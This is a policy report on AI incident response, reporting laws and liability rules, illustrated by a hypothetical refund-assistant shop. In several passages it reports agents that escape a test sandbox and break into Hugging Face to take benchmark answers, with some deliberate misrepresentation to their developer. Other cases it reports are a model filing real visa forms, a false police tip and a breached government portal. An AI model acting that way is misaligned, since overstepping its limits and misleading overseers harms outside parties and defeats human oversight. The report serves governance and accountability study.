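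| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before resuming | Test the repair before switching them on again |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties. 9. Notify government. 10. Share information publicly | Tell the buyer, check the shop's legal duties, and publish an anonymous account |

The Hugging Face incident shows the value of the seventh practice, since OpenAI restarted its tests before it understood what the agents had been doing. Johnson reports that, under the guidance, senior executives should take part in decisions to pause or restart a project after hearing about the risks. The guidance also warns against relying only on AI systems to monitor other AI systems and encourages companies to work with independent outside auditors. Critics quoted by Johnson say OpenAI and Anthropic depend too heavily on a few small research groups, such as METR and Redwood, and should use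 established incident-response firms. OpenAI did consult one, CrowdStrike, but such firms may have less experience than the research groups in studying a model's reasoning.

The agencies define a control incident as an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures an operator has set to define the task or keep it under human oversight. An event can qualify even if it harms nobody outside the organisation. A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so.

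If the refund assistant got around the required approval and paid $250, that could be a control incident. If a separate payment limit stopped the payment, the attempt could be a near miss. An unintentional mistake about the price of a shirt would probably be neither, because the assistant would have stayed within its task.

An action counts as uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. If a customer hid instructions in a message and the assistant obeyed them, the agencies would not treat the result as primarily a control incident. An attack like EchoLeak falls outside the definition for the same reason. The exclusion helps separate agents that exceed their instructions from agents that follow an attacker's instructions. But the shop needs to investigate both kinds of failure, and it often cannot tell which occurred until it has read the logs.

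### Gaps in the shared record

Other organisations can learn from an investigation only if they can find it and compare it with their own experience. The inconsistent definitions that Sidhu and colleagues found make this difficult. Suppose a filter stops the refund assistant's message before the gift recipient sees the address. The public AI Incident Database could include the event because it accepts alleged "near harm". The OECD would call it a hazard, since no harm occurred. The AIAAIC Repository covers only events that become public, so it would probably never include this one.

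Some databases also sort incidents by technical cause, and others by the resulting harm. Sidhu and colleagues think several sets of categories can be useful together because they help answer different questions, but the AI Incident Database has not applied any single set to all its entries. Broad categories can also hide details that matter for a repair. For example, Ezell and colleagues note that a database might classify two accidents with the same self-driving vehicle identically, even though one involved unexpected braking and the other a misidentified stop sign.

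If the gift feature leaks ten addresses before anyone notices, the shop could record one incident with ten victims or ten incidents. It should keep both numbers so that it knows how many faults to investigate and how many customers to help.

Monitoring is even less consistent. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for recording AI near misses, although some other high-risk industries record them routinely. There is also no standard severity scale. Automated monitors miss many incidents too. In one study of cloud services for generative AI, which Sidhu and colleagues cite, people reported 38.3% of the incidents. The shop therefore needs a complaints address that somebody reads. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin about a meeting of more than 400 participants, lists areas for future work that include monitoring, evidence collection, information sharing,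 and clearer responsibilities for developers, deployers and users.

### Turning a finding into a test

The shop can immediately use its investigation to turn the leak into a test item. It starts from the saved conversation, replaces the personal details with invented ones, and recreates the order, tools and permissions. It then writes a scoring rule that fails the assistant if any message contains the buyer's address or if the assistant refuses to help with a valid return. The second condition prevents an assistant from passing by refusing every request.

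Next, the shop runs the test on the unrepaired assistant. If the assistant never fails, the reconstruction may have left out whatever made the leak possible. If it fails in about 2% of runs, the shop has a baseline for judging the repair. By the rule of three, the shop would then need 1,500 independent runs of the repaired assistant without a leak to conclude with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen below 0.2%, a tenfold improvement.

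The wording should vary between runs. The shop can change the product, how the recipient asks, and the detail at risk, such as a phone number instead of an address. It should keep some variations out of tuning, as it did with its launch tests. If the repaired assistant fails only on those, the repair is too narrow. The shop can make test items from near misses in the same way, without waiting for a customer to be harmed.

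OpenAI's evaluation of how often models compromise infrastructure is based on the Hugging Face incident and uses the same benchmark, so it is well suited to detecting a repeat. But OpenAI warns that future incidents may look different. A more general test, based on the finding about unsolved tasks, could give an agent an impossible task and pass it if it says the task is impossible and stops. OpenAI is already expanding its use of training graders that reward this behaviour. For the refund assistant, an equivalent test would involve a customer who insists on a refund for an order that does not exist.

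## Duties to report failures

After the hypothetical shop traces the gift leak to its order tool, it has to decide whom to tell. The buyer deserves an explanation, and the law may require a report to a regulator. California, New York and the European Union have written reporting rules for advanced AI, but these rules apply only to the companies that build the most powerful models, and they mostly cover very serious events.

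### The three main laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Under the enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Frontier developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

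- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

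A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, use the same definition of a critical safety incident. The EU's AI Act instead requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report "serious incidents". The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

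| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duty since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Who reports | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Frontier developers | Frontier developers, but not colleges doing academic research |
| Which events | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, serious harm to property or the environment | The four kinds listed above | The same four kinds |
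| How fast | Without undue delay | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| To whom | The EU's AI Office | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police in 24-hour cases | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, or a suitable authority in 24-hour cases |
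| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

The EU's definition of a serious incident, quoted in DLA Piper (2025), leaves many terms vague. A code of practice that model providers can sign to help show compliance sets deadlines for reporting without "undue delay". act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists two days for disrupted infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. The limit for other serious harm is 15 days. A provider can report before it has finished investigating, but it must record which required information is missing.

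New York's 72-hour reporting period starts when a developer determines or reasonably believes that an incident occurred, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*. California's report need only give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* lists the same contents for New York.

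A company with $10 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $300 million in the EU, based on the figures in Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*. California's maximum is $1 million, or 0.01% of that company's revenue. According to O'Melveny, California's fines apply to "large" frontier developers, which the law defines as those with annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report incidents but do not face that fine.

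None of these laws would require the shop to report the gift leak, because the shop has not built a frontier model. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) describes the AI Act's separate reporting duty for providers of high-risk systems, but a refund assistant would probably not be a high-risk system.

Privacy law is more likely to apply. In the EU and the UK, an organisation generally must tell the regulator about a personal data breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk to the buyer is high, the shop must tell her too. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox who reports and who answers* (2026) explains that these duties apply even without a human attacker.

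*Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) reports that all 50 US states also require companies to notify people of some data breaches. But these laws cover only certain types of personal information, and a name and home address alone would often not qualify. If the shop's shares traded on a US stock exchange, it would also have to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that investors would consider it important.

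### Testing the laws on the Hugging Face incident

When OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems, California's reporting law did not apply, according to the officials who administer it. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported.

In July, Arnold and Llerena's *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) had already compared the incident with the law. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, which rules out the first three kinds of incident. The fourth kind depends on three conditions.

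The first condition is that the model deceived its developer. In July it was unclear whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The outside reviewers later found some minor cases of deliberate misrepresentation, which makes this condition easier to meet.

The model must also have acted outside a test designed to provoke the behaviour. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. That reading seems too broad, because OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking inside a closed environment, not deception of OpenAI or attacks on other companies. Arnold and Llerena think the incident arguably meets this condition.

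The third condition, a materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena consider a break-in with limited financial harm too remote from mass injury or billion-dollar damage. The agents arguably evaded control and carried out a cyberattack, both of which appear in the law's definition of catastrophic risk. But the definition also requires a risk of harm on a huge scale, and stealing the answers to a benchmark is weak evidence of that risk.

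Arnold and Llerena's main objection is that the law gets the order wrong. A developer has a duty to report only once it knows that a model was deceptive or has become more dangerous, but often only an investigation can establish this. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 is not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That is reasonable, but an attack by a company's own agents on another company is among the events a government would most want to know about. OpenAI originally opposed the law but has since asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

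OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office. The office found the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to notify the office.

One dispute is whether the incident caused a harm on the Act's list. It killed nobody and did not disrupt critical infrastructure, and it is doubtful that it caused any of the other listed harms. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but Fischer and Presta point out that this guidance is not binding.

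The other dispute is over the Act's exemption for research, testing and development of models that are not yet on the market. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, concludes that this exemption probably puts the incident outside the reporting rules. But the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and MLex (2026) reports that nobody is sure how it applies when a model escapes from a closed test into real systems.

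Bastians and Herbosch (2026) take a position between these views in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting, If We're Lucky*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare. They argue that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

The case shows how luck could matter. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a more capable model, and OpenAI described only the second as "pre-release". If the unreleased model had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a stronger claim to the testing exemption. The target was also partly a matter of chance. If the agents had expected to find the answers on a hospital's servers and had disrupted patient care, the harm would have fitted the definition much more easily, even though the developer's precautions and the models' behaviour could have been the same.

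Uncertain rules also lead to uneven reporting. A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that OpenAI filed no formal report about another security incident, known as RubyGems, although the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company.

### The White House demand and the three clocks

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had taken several unintended actions during testing. One model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa application. The copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete applications between May and August, and the department processed none of them. Another model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police.

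According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said that AI developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. A few days later, the Force put Emil Michael, a senior Department of War official, in charge of designing a process for these reports.

The demand does not appear to be legally binding. In September, Merken and Scarcella found no broad federal requirement to disclose dangerous model behaviour that had not yet caused concrete harm. Fischer and Presta wrote on 30 November that no federal law clearly required companies to report breakouts. Developers still have reasons to comply, such as avoiding stricter rules. If a company conceals known dangers while advertising its safety, the Federal Trade Commission could also pursue it for deceiving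 consumers.

"Immediately" is also ambiguous unless we know when the time starts to run. Hoefer uses the police tip to distinguish between when an incident occurs, when the developer detects it, and when the developer notifies the people affected.

| | Occurrence | Detection | Notification |
|---|---|---|---|
| False police tip | July | Late September | Early October |
| Gift leak at the shop (invented) | Day 0 | Day 40 | Day 43 at the latest, under the 72-hour privacy rule |

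The police criticised a delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting the tip, most of it before detection. Reporting deadlines generally start when the company discovers the incident, so even a 24-hour deadline would have saved only a week or two. Likewise, the shop in the gift leak could obey the privacy rule and still tell the buyer six weeks late.

A shorter deadline would help when a company knows about an incident and waits to report it. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI took a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal, and did so by writing to a general public inbox. OpenAI has apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

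Starting the time limit at discovery also gives companies a reason not to look hard for failures. New York's "reasonably believing" standard is a modest improvement, because a developer cannot postpone its report until it is certain. The Hugging Face case shows how much the starting point can matter. If the unauthorised activity that an OpenAI team saw in late May had been reportable, California's 15-day limit would have expired by mid-June, before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Counted from the security alert of 19 July, it would have expired on 3 August.

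Regulators could reduce this problem by requiring developers to monitor their models and state all three dates in their reports. The only date California's form must include is the date of the incident, so a reader could not tell whether the developer noticed it after an hour or after three months.

### GovAI's recommendations

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief by a think tank, reviewed these gaps in September 2026. It makes seven recommendations:

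1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable attribution, so that people can tell whose agent did something.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Encourage candid, early reports by testing safe harbours, which give legal protection to companies that report.
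7. Make developers plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

The second recommendation would settle the argument about the EU's testing exemption. The third and fifth address weaknesses in the outside review of the Hugging Face incident, which needed OpenAI's permission and relied on incomplete records. Better attribution would have helped identify the person behind the OpenClaw attack.

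The first recommendation depends on which harm a near miss is measured against. The agents did break into Hugging Face, so this was an ordinary security incident. It could count as a near miss only relative to a worse outcome, such as the catastrophes in California's law. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, avoid this problem by defining incidents broadly, as events that caused or could have caused real-world harm.

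Such a broad definition could produce far too many reports. Suppose a payment limit blocks one wrong payment by the refund assistant in every 1,000 conversations. If the shop handles a million conversations a year, it would have 1,000 near misses, and a regulator who received them all might overlook an important one.

Arnold and Llerena suggest requiring less detail when a rule covers more events. A law that requires only a short notice can cover many events, while detailed reports can be limited to the most serious ones. Companies could report less urgent events periodically, so the shop could report its 1,000 blocked payments as a single figure each year. An agency with the power to adjust the rules could drop a type of event once people understood it well. This seems better than California's approach, which combines a very high threshold with a report that is only a few lines long.

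### Candour and legal risk

A useful incident report describes what failed, when the company found out, what its engineers knew and which safeguards did not work. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor would want the same information. Suppose the head of IT writes in her report that she had warned the managing director about gift receipts before the launch. Other shops could learn from this, but the buyer's lawyer could use it to show that the shop had known of the danger.

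Companies have some reason to worry that reporting failures will bring scrutiny. California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI after a series of incidents involving its models, as CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reported. Arnold and Llerena warn that while reporting remains mostly voluntary, companies that volunteer information will face more scrutiny than those that keep quiet. UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026) quotes a warning that badly designed rules could discourage voluntary reports.

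These examples do not prove that OpenAI would have been safer keeping quiet. Hugging Face had announced the break-in five days before OpenAI admitted its part, and investigators would probably have kept looking for the source. A company is more tempted to stay silent when nobody outside it can see the failure. Reporting laws are most valuable in those cases, so the concern about candour is serious.

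One option is to keep incident reports confidential, as California does by exempting them from its public records law. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to a portal where developers and members of the public can file them. But confidentiality doesn't protect a company from prosecutors. The attorney general, who enforces SB 53, may pass the reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government.

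Secrecy also makes it hard to check whether the law works. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. California will publish anonymised summaries from 2027 and New York from 2028. Few companies build frontier models, so readers may be able to guess which company a summary describes. An agency that tries to prevent this may have to leave out the useful details.

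Safe harbours deal with the legal risk more directly. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes protecting companies from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. Legislators could interpret this narrowly or broadly. A narrow safe harbour would stop the buyer's lawyer from using the shop's report as evidence, but she could still demand the original conversation, the order tool's settings and the head of IT's testimony. A broad one would excuse the shop from compensating the buyer because it had reported the leak, so the buyer would bear the loss while everyone else benefited from the information.

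The narrow version is fairer, but the buyer might still lose her case without the head of IT's admission, which might be the clearest proof of what the shop knew. To limit this risk, the law could withdraw the protection from any company that reports late, leaves out important facts or destroys its logs. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* also describes an incentive that doesn't affect victims' rights, in which developers pay a deposit when they join the scheme and get it back in stages if they participate in good faith.

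Aviation has used a similar arrangement for decades. In the United States, pilots can report their mistakes to NASA, which removes identifying details, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days. The waiver does not cover accidents or crimes. The agency that learns from the reports is therefore separate from the one that punishes, a choice Wei and Heim also examine in their study of nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries. This arrangement is harder to apply to AI companies, because there are thousands of pilots for every frontier developer, so removing a company's name does much less to hide its identity, and one company's mistake may be more harmful than one pilot's.

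Public disclosure has advantages that neither alternative has. After the Hugging Face incident, academics, policy specialists and employees of OpenAI and its competitors publicly examined what was known and identified important unanswered questions. Arnold and Llerena think this will lead to a better investigation. People affected by a failure also need to hear about it to protect themselves. But a detailed public account may help attackers, and lawyers will try to remove anything that could be used against the company.

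It makes sense to use more than one channel because the buyer, the regulator and other shops need different information. The shop should promptly tell the buyer what it disclosed and to whom, regardless of any protection its other reports have. The regulator needs the full account, including the ignored warning, and a narrow safe harbour would make the shop more willing to provide it. Other shops can learn from a public summary, published after the repair, that an order tool can give a buyer's address to someone with a gift receipt.

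### Ordinary deployments and open models

Most of the failures in the earlier sections would never be reported to these agencies. Replit's deleted database and New York City's bad legal advice involved no deaths, injuries or billion-dollar damage, and an organization doesn't have to be a frontier developer to cause failures like these.

Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that a computing-power threshold is the wrong criterion for agents. They would instead consider how independently a system acts, where people use it and which tools it can operate. By these criteria, a small model that can send payments may matter more than a large one that only drafts emails. They cite a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads.

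If the shop ran its assistant on an open model, whose weights anyone can download, the developer would have no record of the gift leak and could not report it. Matias and Zhang therefore want reporting to cover the whole supply chain, including the organisations that deploy models. If ten shops used the same order tool and each had one leak, each shop might treat its leak as an isolated mistake, but an agency with all ten reports could find the common cause.

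The main argument against wider coverage is the expense and work of reporting. California's legislators said they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. A small company may have nobody who can write an incident report, and it might stop looking for failures if each one meant more paperwork. Matias and Zhang recommend infrastructure that makes reporting cheaper and common standards for what a report contains. A sensible rule for deployers might apply only to assistants that can spend money, change records or open personal data, and only when a failure affects real people. A one-page form would be enough for most cases.

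California may not consider such a change soon. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to three definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but these cover only which models and developers count as "frontier", not what counts as a critical safety incident. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) consider the law a critical first step but say that California will need to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. For now, the state encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving less powerful models, and members of the public can use the same portal. The shop's best option is probably to submit an anonymous account of the gift leak to a public incident database, where the other nine shops might find it.

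## Choosing a liability rule and insuring against failures

Telling the buyer that the assistant revealed her address does not compensate her. Suppose the gift went to a relative she had been avoiding, and she then spent $1,000 on new locks and an alarm. The liability rule determines whether the shop must repay her, and its ability to pay may depend on its insurance.

### What the injured person must prove

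Under any of the four main rules, the buyer must show that she suffered a loss and that the leak caused it. The rules differ in what else she has to prove:

| Rule | Who pays | What else the buyer must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Whoever was careless | The shop or the developer took less than reasonable care, and reasonable care would have prevented the leak |
| Product liability | Usually the producer | The product had a defect, and the defect led to the leak |
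| Strict liability | Whoever carries on the activity | Nothing, if the law applies this rule to the activity |
| Employer-like liability | The shop | The assistant was acting for the shop and did something that would be wrongful if an employee did it |

Negligence is the most common rule. A careless shop might argue that nobody could have foreseen this leak, and courts do sometimes excuse freak accidents. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) objects that such excuses discourage people from learning about risks, and that any accident looks extraordinarily unlikely if described in enough detail. The shop also knew before the launch that leaks were possible. *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* (Monroy) warns companies that jurors may treat unexpected AI behaviour as foreseeable evidence of inadequate safeguards.

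Under a negligence rule, the buyer gets nothing if the shop took every reasonable precaution and its assistant leaked her address anyway. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, therefore questions whether negligence is an adequate framework for AI agents if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk.

Product liability developed partly because injured people struggled to prove that manufacturers had been negligent. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that courts have reduced or removed that burden since the mid-twentieth century. The rule is strictest for manufacturing defects, where one item departs from its design, such as a cracked bottle. That strictness rarely helps with a language model, because every copy has the same weights. The buyer would usually have to challenge the design instead, and many American courts would expect her to identify a safer alternative. That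 is hard when even the developer cannot say what in the training caused the leak. She would do better in a court that asks how safe consumers can reasonably expect a product to be, because nobody expects a refund assistant to give out addresses. However, product liability mostly covers injuries and damaged property, so it might not cover the cost of her locks and alarm.

Under strict liability, the shop pays whether or not it could have foreseen the leak, so unpredictability hardly matters. But the buyer must first persuade a court to apply strict liability, which courts generally reserve for activities that are uncommon and remain highly dangerous even with reasonable care. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, argues that courts should drop the requirement that the activity be uncommon. The refund assistant would probably fail the danger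 requirement too, because its mistakes are rarely as serious as accidents with explosives.

Employer-like liability would make the company that deploys an assistant responsible for its mistakes, as an employer is for those of its staff. In *AI and Liability*, the security expert Schneier (2026) argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. He points out that if companies had to pay for their employees' errors but not for their software's, they would have a reason to replace people with AI even when it did worse work. This rule helps the buyer because an employer can be liable for an employee's mistake without having foreseen it.

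The comparison between AI agents and employees is imperfect. A court can ask whether an employee was careless, but software has no duty of care, so the court would have to ask what a careful person would have done in its place. Employers are also usually not liable when employees act outside their jobs. An agent that breaks into another company's systems has certainly gone beyond its task, but unlike an employee, it has no activities outside its work, and the company that deployed it chose its tools and permissions. It seems fairer for that company to pay for the damage than for the victim to.

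### How much care, and how many conversations

In *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), Shavell bases his best-known argument for strict liability on the difference between how carefully people do something and how much of it they do. A driver can reduce accidents by driving carefully or by driving less, but a negligence rule generally controls only how carefully people drive.

Suppose the refund assistant causes 300 failures a year, the upper bound from the shop's earlier test, and each costs a customer $1,000. A $50,000 precaution, such as software that checks outgoing messages, would prevent 100 of them. Because the precaution saves customers $100,000, a court applying negligence would expect the shop to buy it. Customers would still lose $200,000 from the other 200 failures, but the shop would not have to compensate them.

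The shop earns $200,000 a year from the assistant before buying the precaution and $150,000 after. Its choices look like this:

| The shop's choice | Profit under negligence | Profit under strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| Run the assistant without the precaution | $200,000 − $300,000 = −$100,000 | $200,000 − $300,000 = −$100,000 |
| Run it with the precaution | $150,000 | $150,000 − $200,000 = −$50,000 |
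| Stop the service | $0 | $0 |

If the shop runs the assistant, it will buy the precaution under either rule. Under negligence it will keep the service, even though it earns $150,000 a year while its customers lose $200,000. Under strict liability it would have to cover those losses and would lose $50,000 a year, so it will stop or shrink the service.

Shrinking makes sense if some conversations are much riskier than others. Suppose routine claims bring in $140,000 of the $200,000 and cause only 40 of the remaining 200 failures, while disputed claims bring in $60,000 and cause the other 160. Suppose 70 of the 100 failures the precaution prevents involve routine claims, so it is worth buying even for those alone. Under strict liability, the shop would pass disputed claims to staff and earn $50,000 from routine claims ($140,000 − $50,000 − $40,000). Under negligence, it would let the assistant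 handle both.

A firm liable only for negligence generally expands until one more conversation earns just enough to cover the cost of handling it carefully. Under strict liability, each conversation must also earn enough to cover its expected harm, which is the probability of a failure multiplied by the cost of that failure. Courts could in theory find a shop negligent for handling too many conversations, but they would have to work out how many it should have handled. Shavell makes the same point about precautions that courts cannot observe, such as how often a driver checks her mirror. The shop's equivalent might be how attentively its staff read the assistant's records.

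This argument works best when the victims are strangers to the firm, such as a company whose systems another firm's agent attacks. When the victims are customers, the effect of a liability rule depends on what they know about the risk. In Shavell's model, if customers knew exactly how risky each shop's assistant was, even a shop with no liability would take proper care, because customers would pay less at a riskier shop. If they knew only the average risk, a negligence rule would be enough to produce both the right level of care and the right volume of sales. If they misjudge the risk, strict liability is needed to correct the volume of sales. Customers are likely to misjudge it here, because few people investigate a shop's refund software before they buy something.

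The example also assumes that customers can win when the shop is negligent. If the shop skips the precaution, it causes 300 failures, and nobody can tell which 100 the precaution would have prevented. Each customer can show only a one-in-three chance that the precaution would have helped her. Courts traditionally require a probability above 50%, so a strict court could reject all 300 claims, and the shop would then save money by skipping the precaution.

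Shavell discusses an alternative in which defendants pay in proportion to the probability that they caused the harm. Each customer would get about $333, and the shop would pay $100,000 in total, which equals the harm the missing precaution would have prevented and exceeds the precaution's cost. For failures that occur at random, proportional liability may be as important as the choice between negligence and strict liability.

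### The case for strict liability

To apply negligence well, a court must know what precautions were available, what they cost and how much harm each would have prevented. Under strict liability, it needs to establish only the harm and its cause. This is a large advantage for AI because developers are still discovering which precautions work. Strict liability also gives firms a reason to look for better precautions before any court requires them.

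Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, wants strict liability for the most advanced AI. In Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, he compares developing such systems to keeping wild animals or blasting with dynamite. But he recognises that ordinary damages cannot deter the worst disasters, because a company has no financial reason to care about harm beyond the amount that would bankrupt it and exhaust its insurance.

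In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes using punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation, to make developers pay for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happens. A developer would pay them after a smaller, related accident whose damages it could afford. *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* says the aim is for companies to expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause.

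As a hypothetical example, suppose a new system has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe that costs $10 trillion. The expected harm is $1 billion. If the developer could pay at most $20 billion, its expected payment is only $2 million, which leaves $998 million of expected harm that it can ignore. Suppose the same weakness also has a 10% chance of causing a $10 million accident. If a court adds $9.98 billion in punitive damages whenever that accident happens, the developer's expected payment rises by $998 million, which makes up the difference.

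Economists already accept a version of this idea for injurers who sometimes escape detection. If only a quarter of leaks are discovered, Shavell's formula would make the shop pay four times the harm from each discovered leak. Weil extends this approach to companies that escape full liability because they cannot pay.

The calculation depends on an estimate of catastrophic risk that nobody can check. If the true chance were one in 100,000, the punitive award should be about a tenth as large. Courts also usually reserve punitive damages for very bad conduct, so Weil's version would require a change in the law.

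A developer could also prevent the small accidents without making the catastrophe less likely, as Weil acknowledges in a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He would make the award depend heavily on how much preventing the small accident would also reduce the large risk. That is sensible, but it adds another number for each side's experts to dispute. Some catastrophes may also come without any smaller accident first. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil accepts that liability handles these poorly and that it cannot charge one company for making its rivals hurry.

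Insurance exclusions could make the proposal less effective. According to a 2026 talk announced by Harvard College, Weil's framework includes insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. But PropertyCasualty360 (2025) describes a new standard clause for general liability policies that excludes punitive damages. A developer whose policy had that clause would have to pay the $9.98 billion itself, and many could not.

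In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) considers liability the most direct answer to the central problem of advanced AI, and disagrees with scholars who regard it as a way to fill gaps until regulators act. He has a good case for accidents that companies can pay for, but a disaster that gives no warning seems to require a rule that applies before it happens.

### The case against strict liability

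A firm that must pay for all the harm it causes may give up a service whose benefits go mostly to other people. Suppose customers value faster refunds at $80,000 a year but the shop does not charge for them. The service would be worth $30,000 more than the harm it causes ($150,000 + $80,000 − $200,000), yet the shop would still close it under strict liability. The shop could avoid this by charging a small fee for instant refunds, but a hospital or a charity might find that harder.

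Lawsuits are also an expensive way to compensate people. Shavell cites estimates that the legal system costs a dollar or more for every dollar victims receive. Paying customers $200,000 could therefore cost another $200,000. Strict liability tends to produce more claims than negligence, though each is simpler because nobody has to argue about whether the defendant took enough care. *Law Proofing the Future* favors private insurance for unexpected harm, as with car accidents and medical bills. That would compensate people more cheaply, but a customer's own insurance gives the shop no reason to reduce its failures.

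People may take less care if someone else will always pay for their losses. For example, a company might give a coding agent access to the only copy of its database. The usual solution is a defence of contributory negligence, under which the company would recover nothing if it had failed to keep a reasonable backup. The defence again gives the company a reason to take care, but not a reason to use the agent less, even if every use carries some risk.

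Strict liability also works less well when several parties can prevent the harm. Suppose the shop and the developer each pay half of all losses. A $60,000 precaution that prevents $100,000 of harm would save the buyer only $50,000, so neither would buy it alone. They could solve this by sharing the cost under their contract, if the developer agrees. Under negligence, either could be liable for the full loss if it failed to take proper care.

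The most serious objection to strict liability is that many firms are too poor to pay. Suppose the shop's owners withdraw the profits as they earn them, so that customers could recover at most $100,000. Under negligence, the owners would still buy the $50,000 precaution, because it frees them from a $100,000 bill. Under strict liability, they would pay $100,000 with or without the precaution, so they would skip it. They would also keep the service running, since the $200,000 they earn exceeds the $100,000 they can lose. Strict liability would then reduce neither the carelessness nor the volume, and customers would still bear $200,000 of the $300,000 in losses.

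Shavell lists remedies including minimum asset requirements, compulsory insurance, direct regulation, and liability for a richer party with some control over the risk. For the refund assistant, that party would be the developer, although it cannot see everything the shop does.

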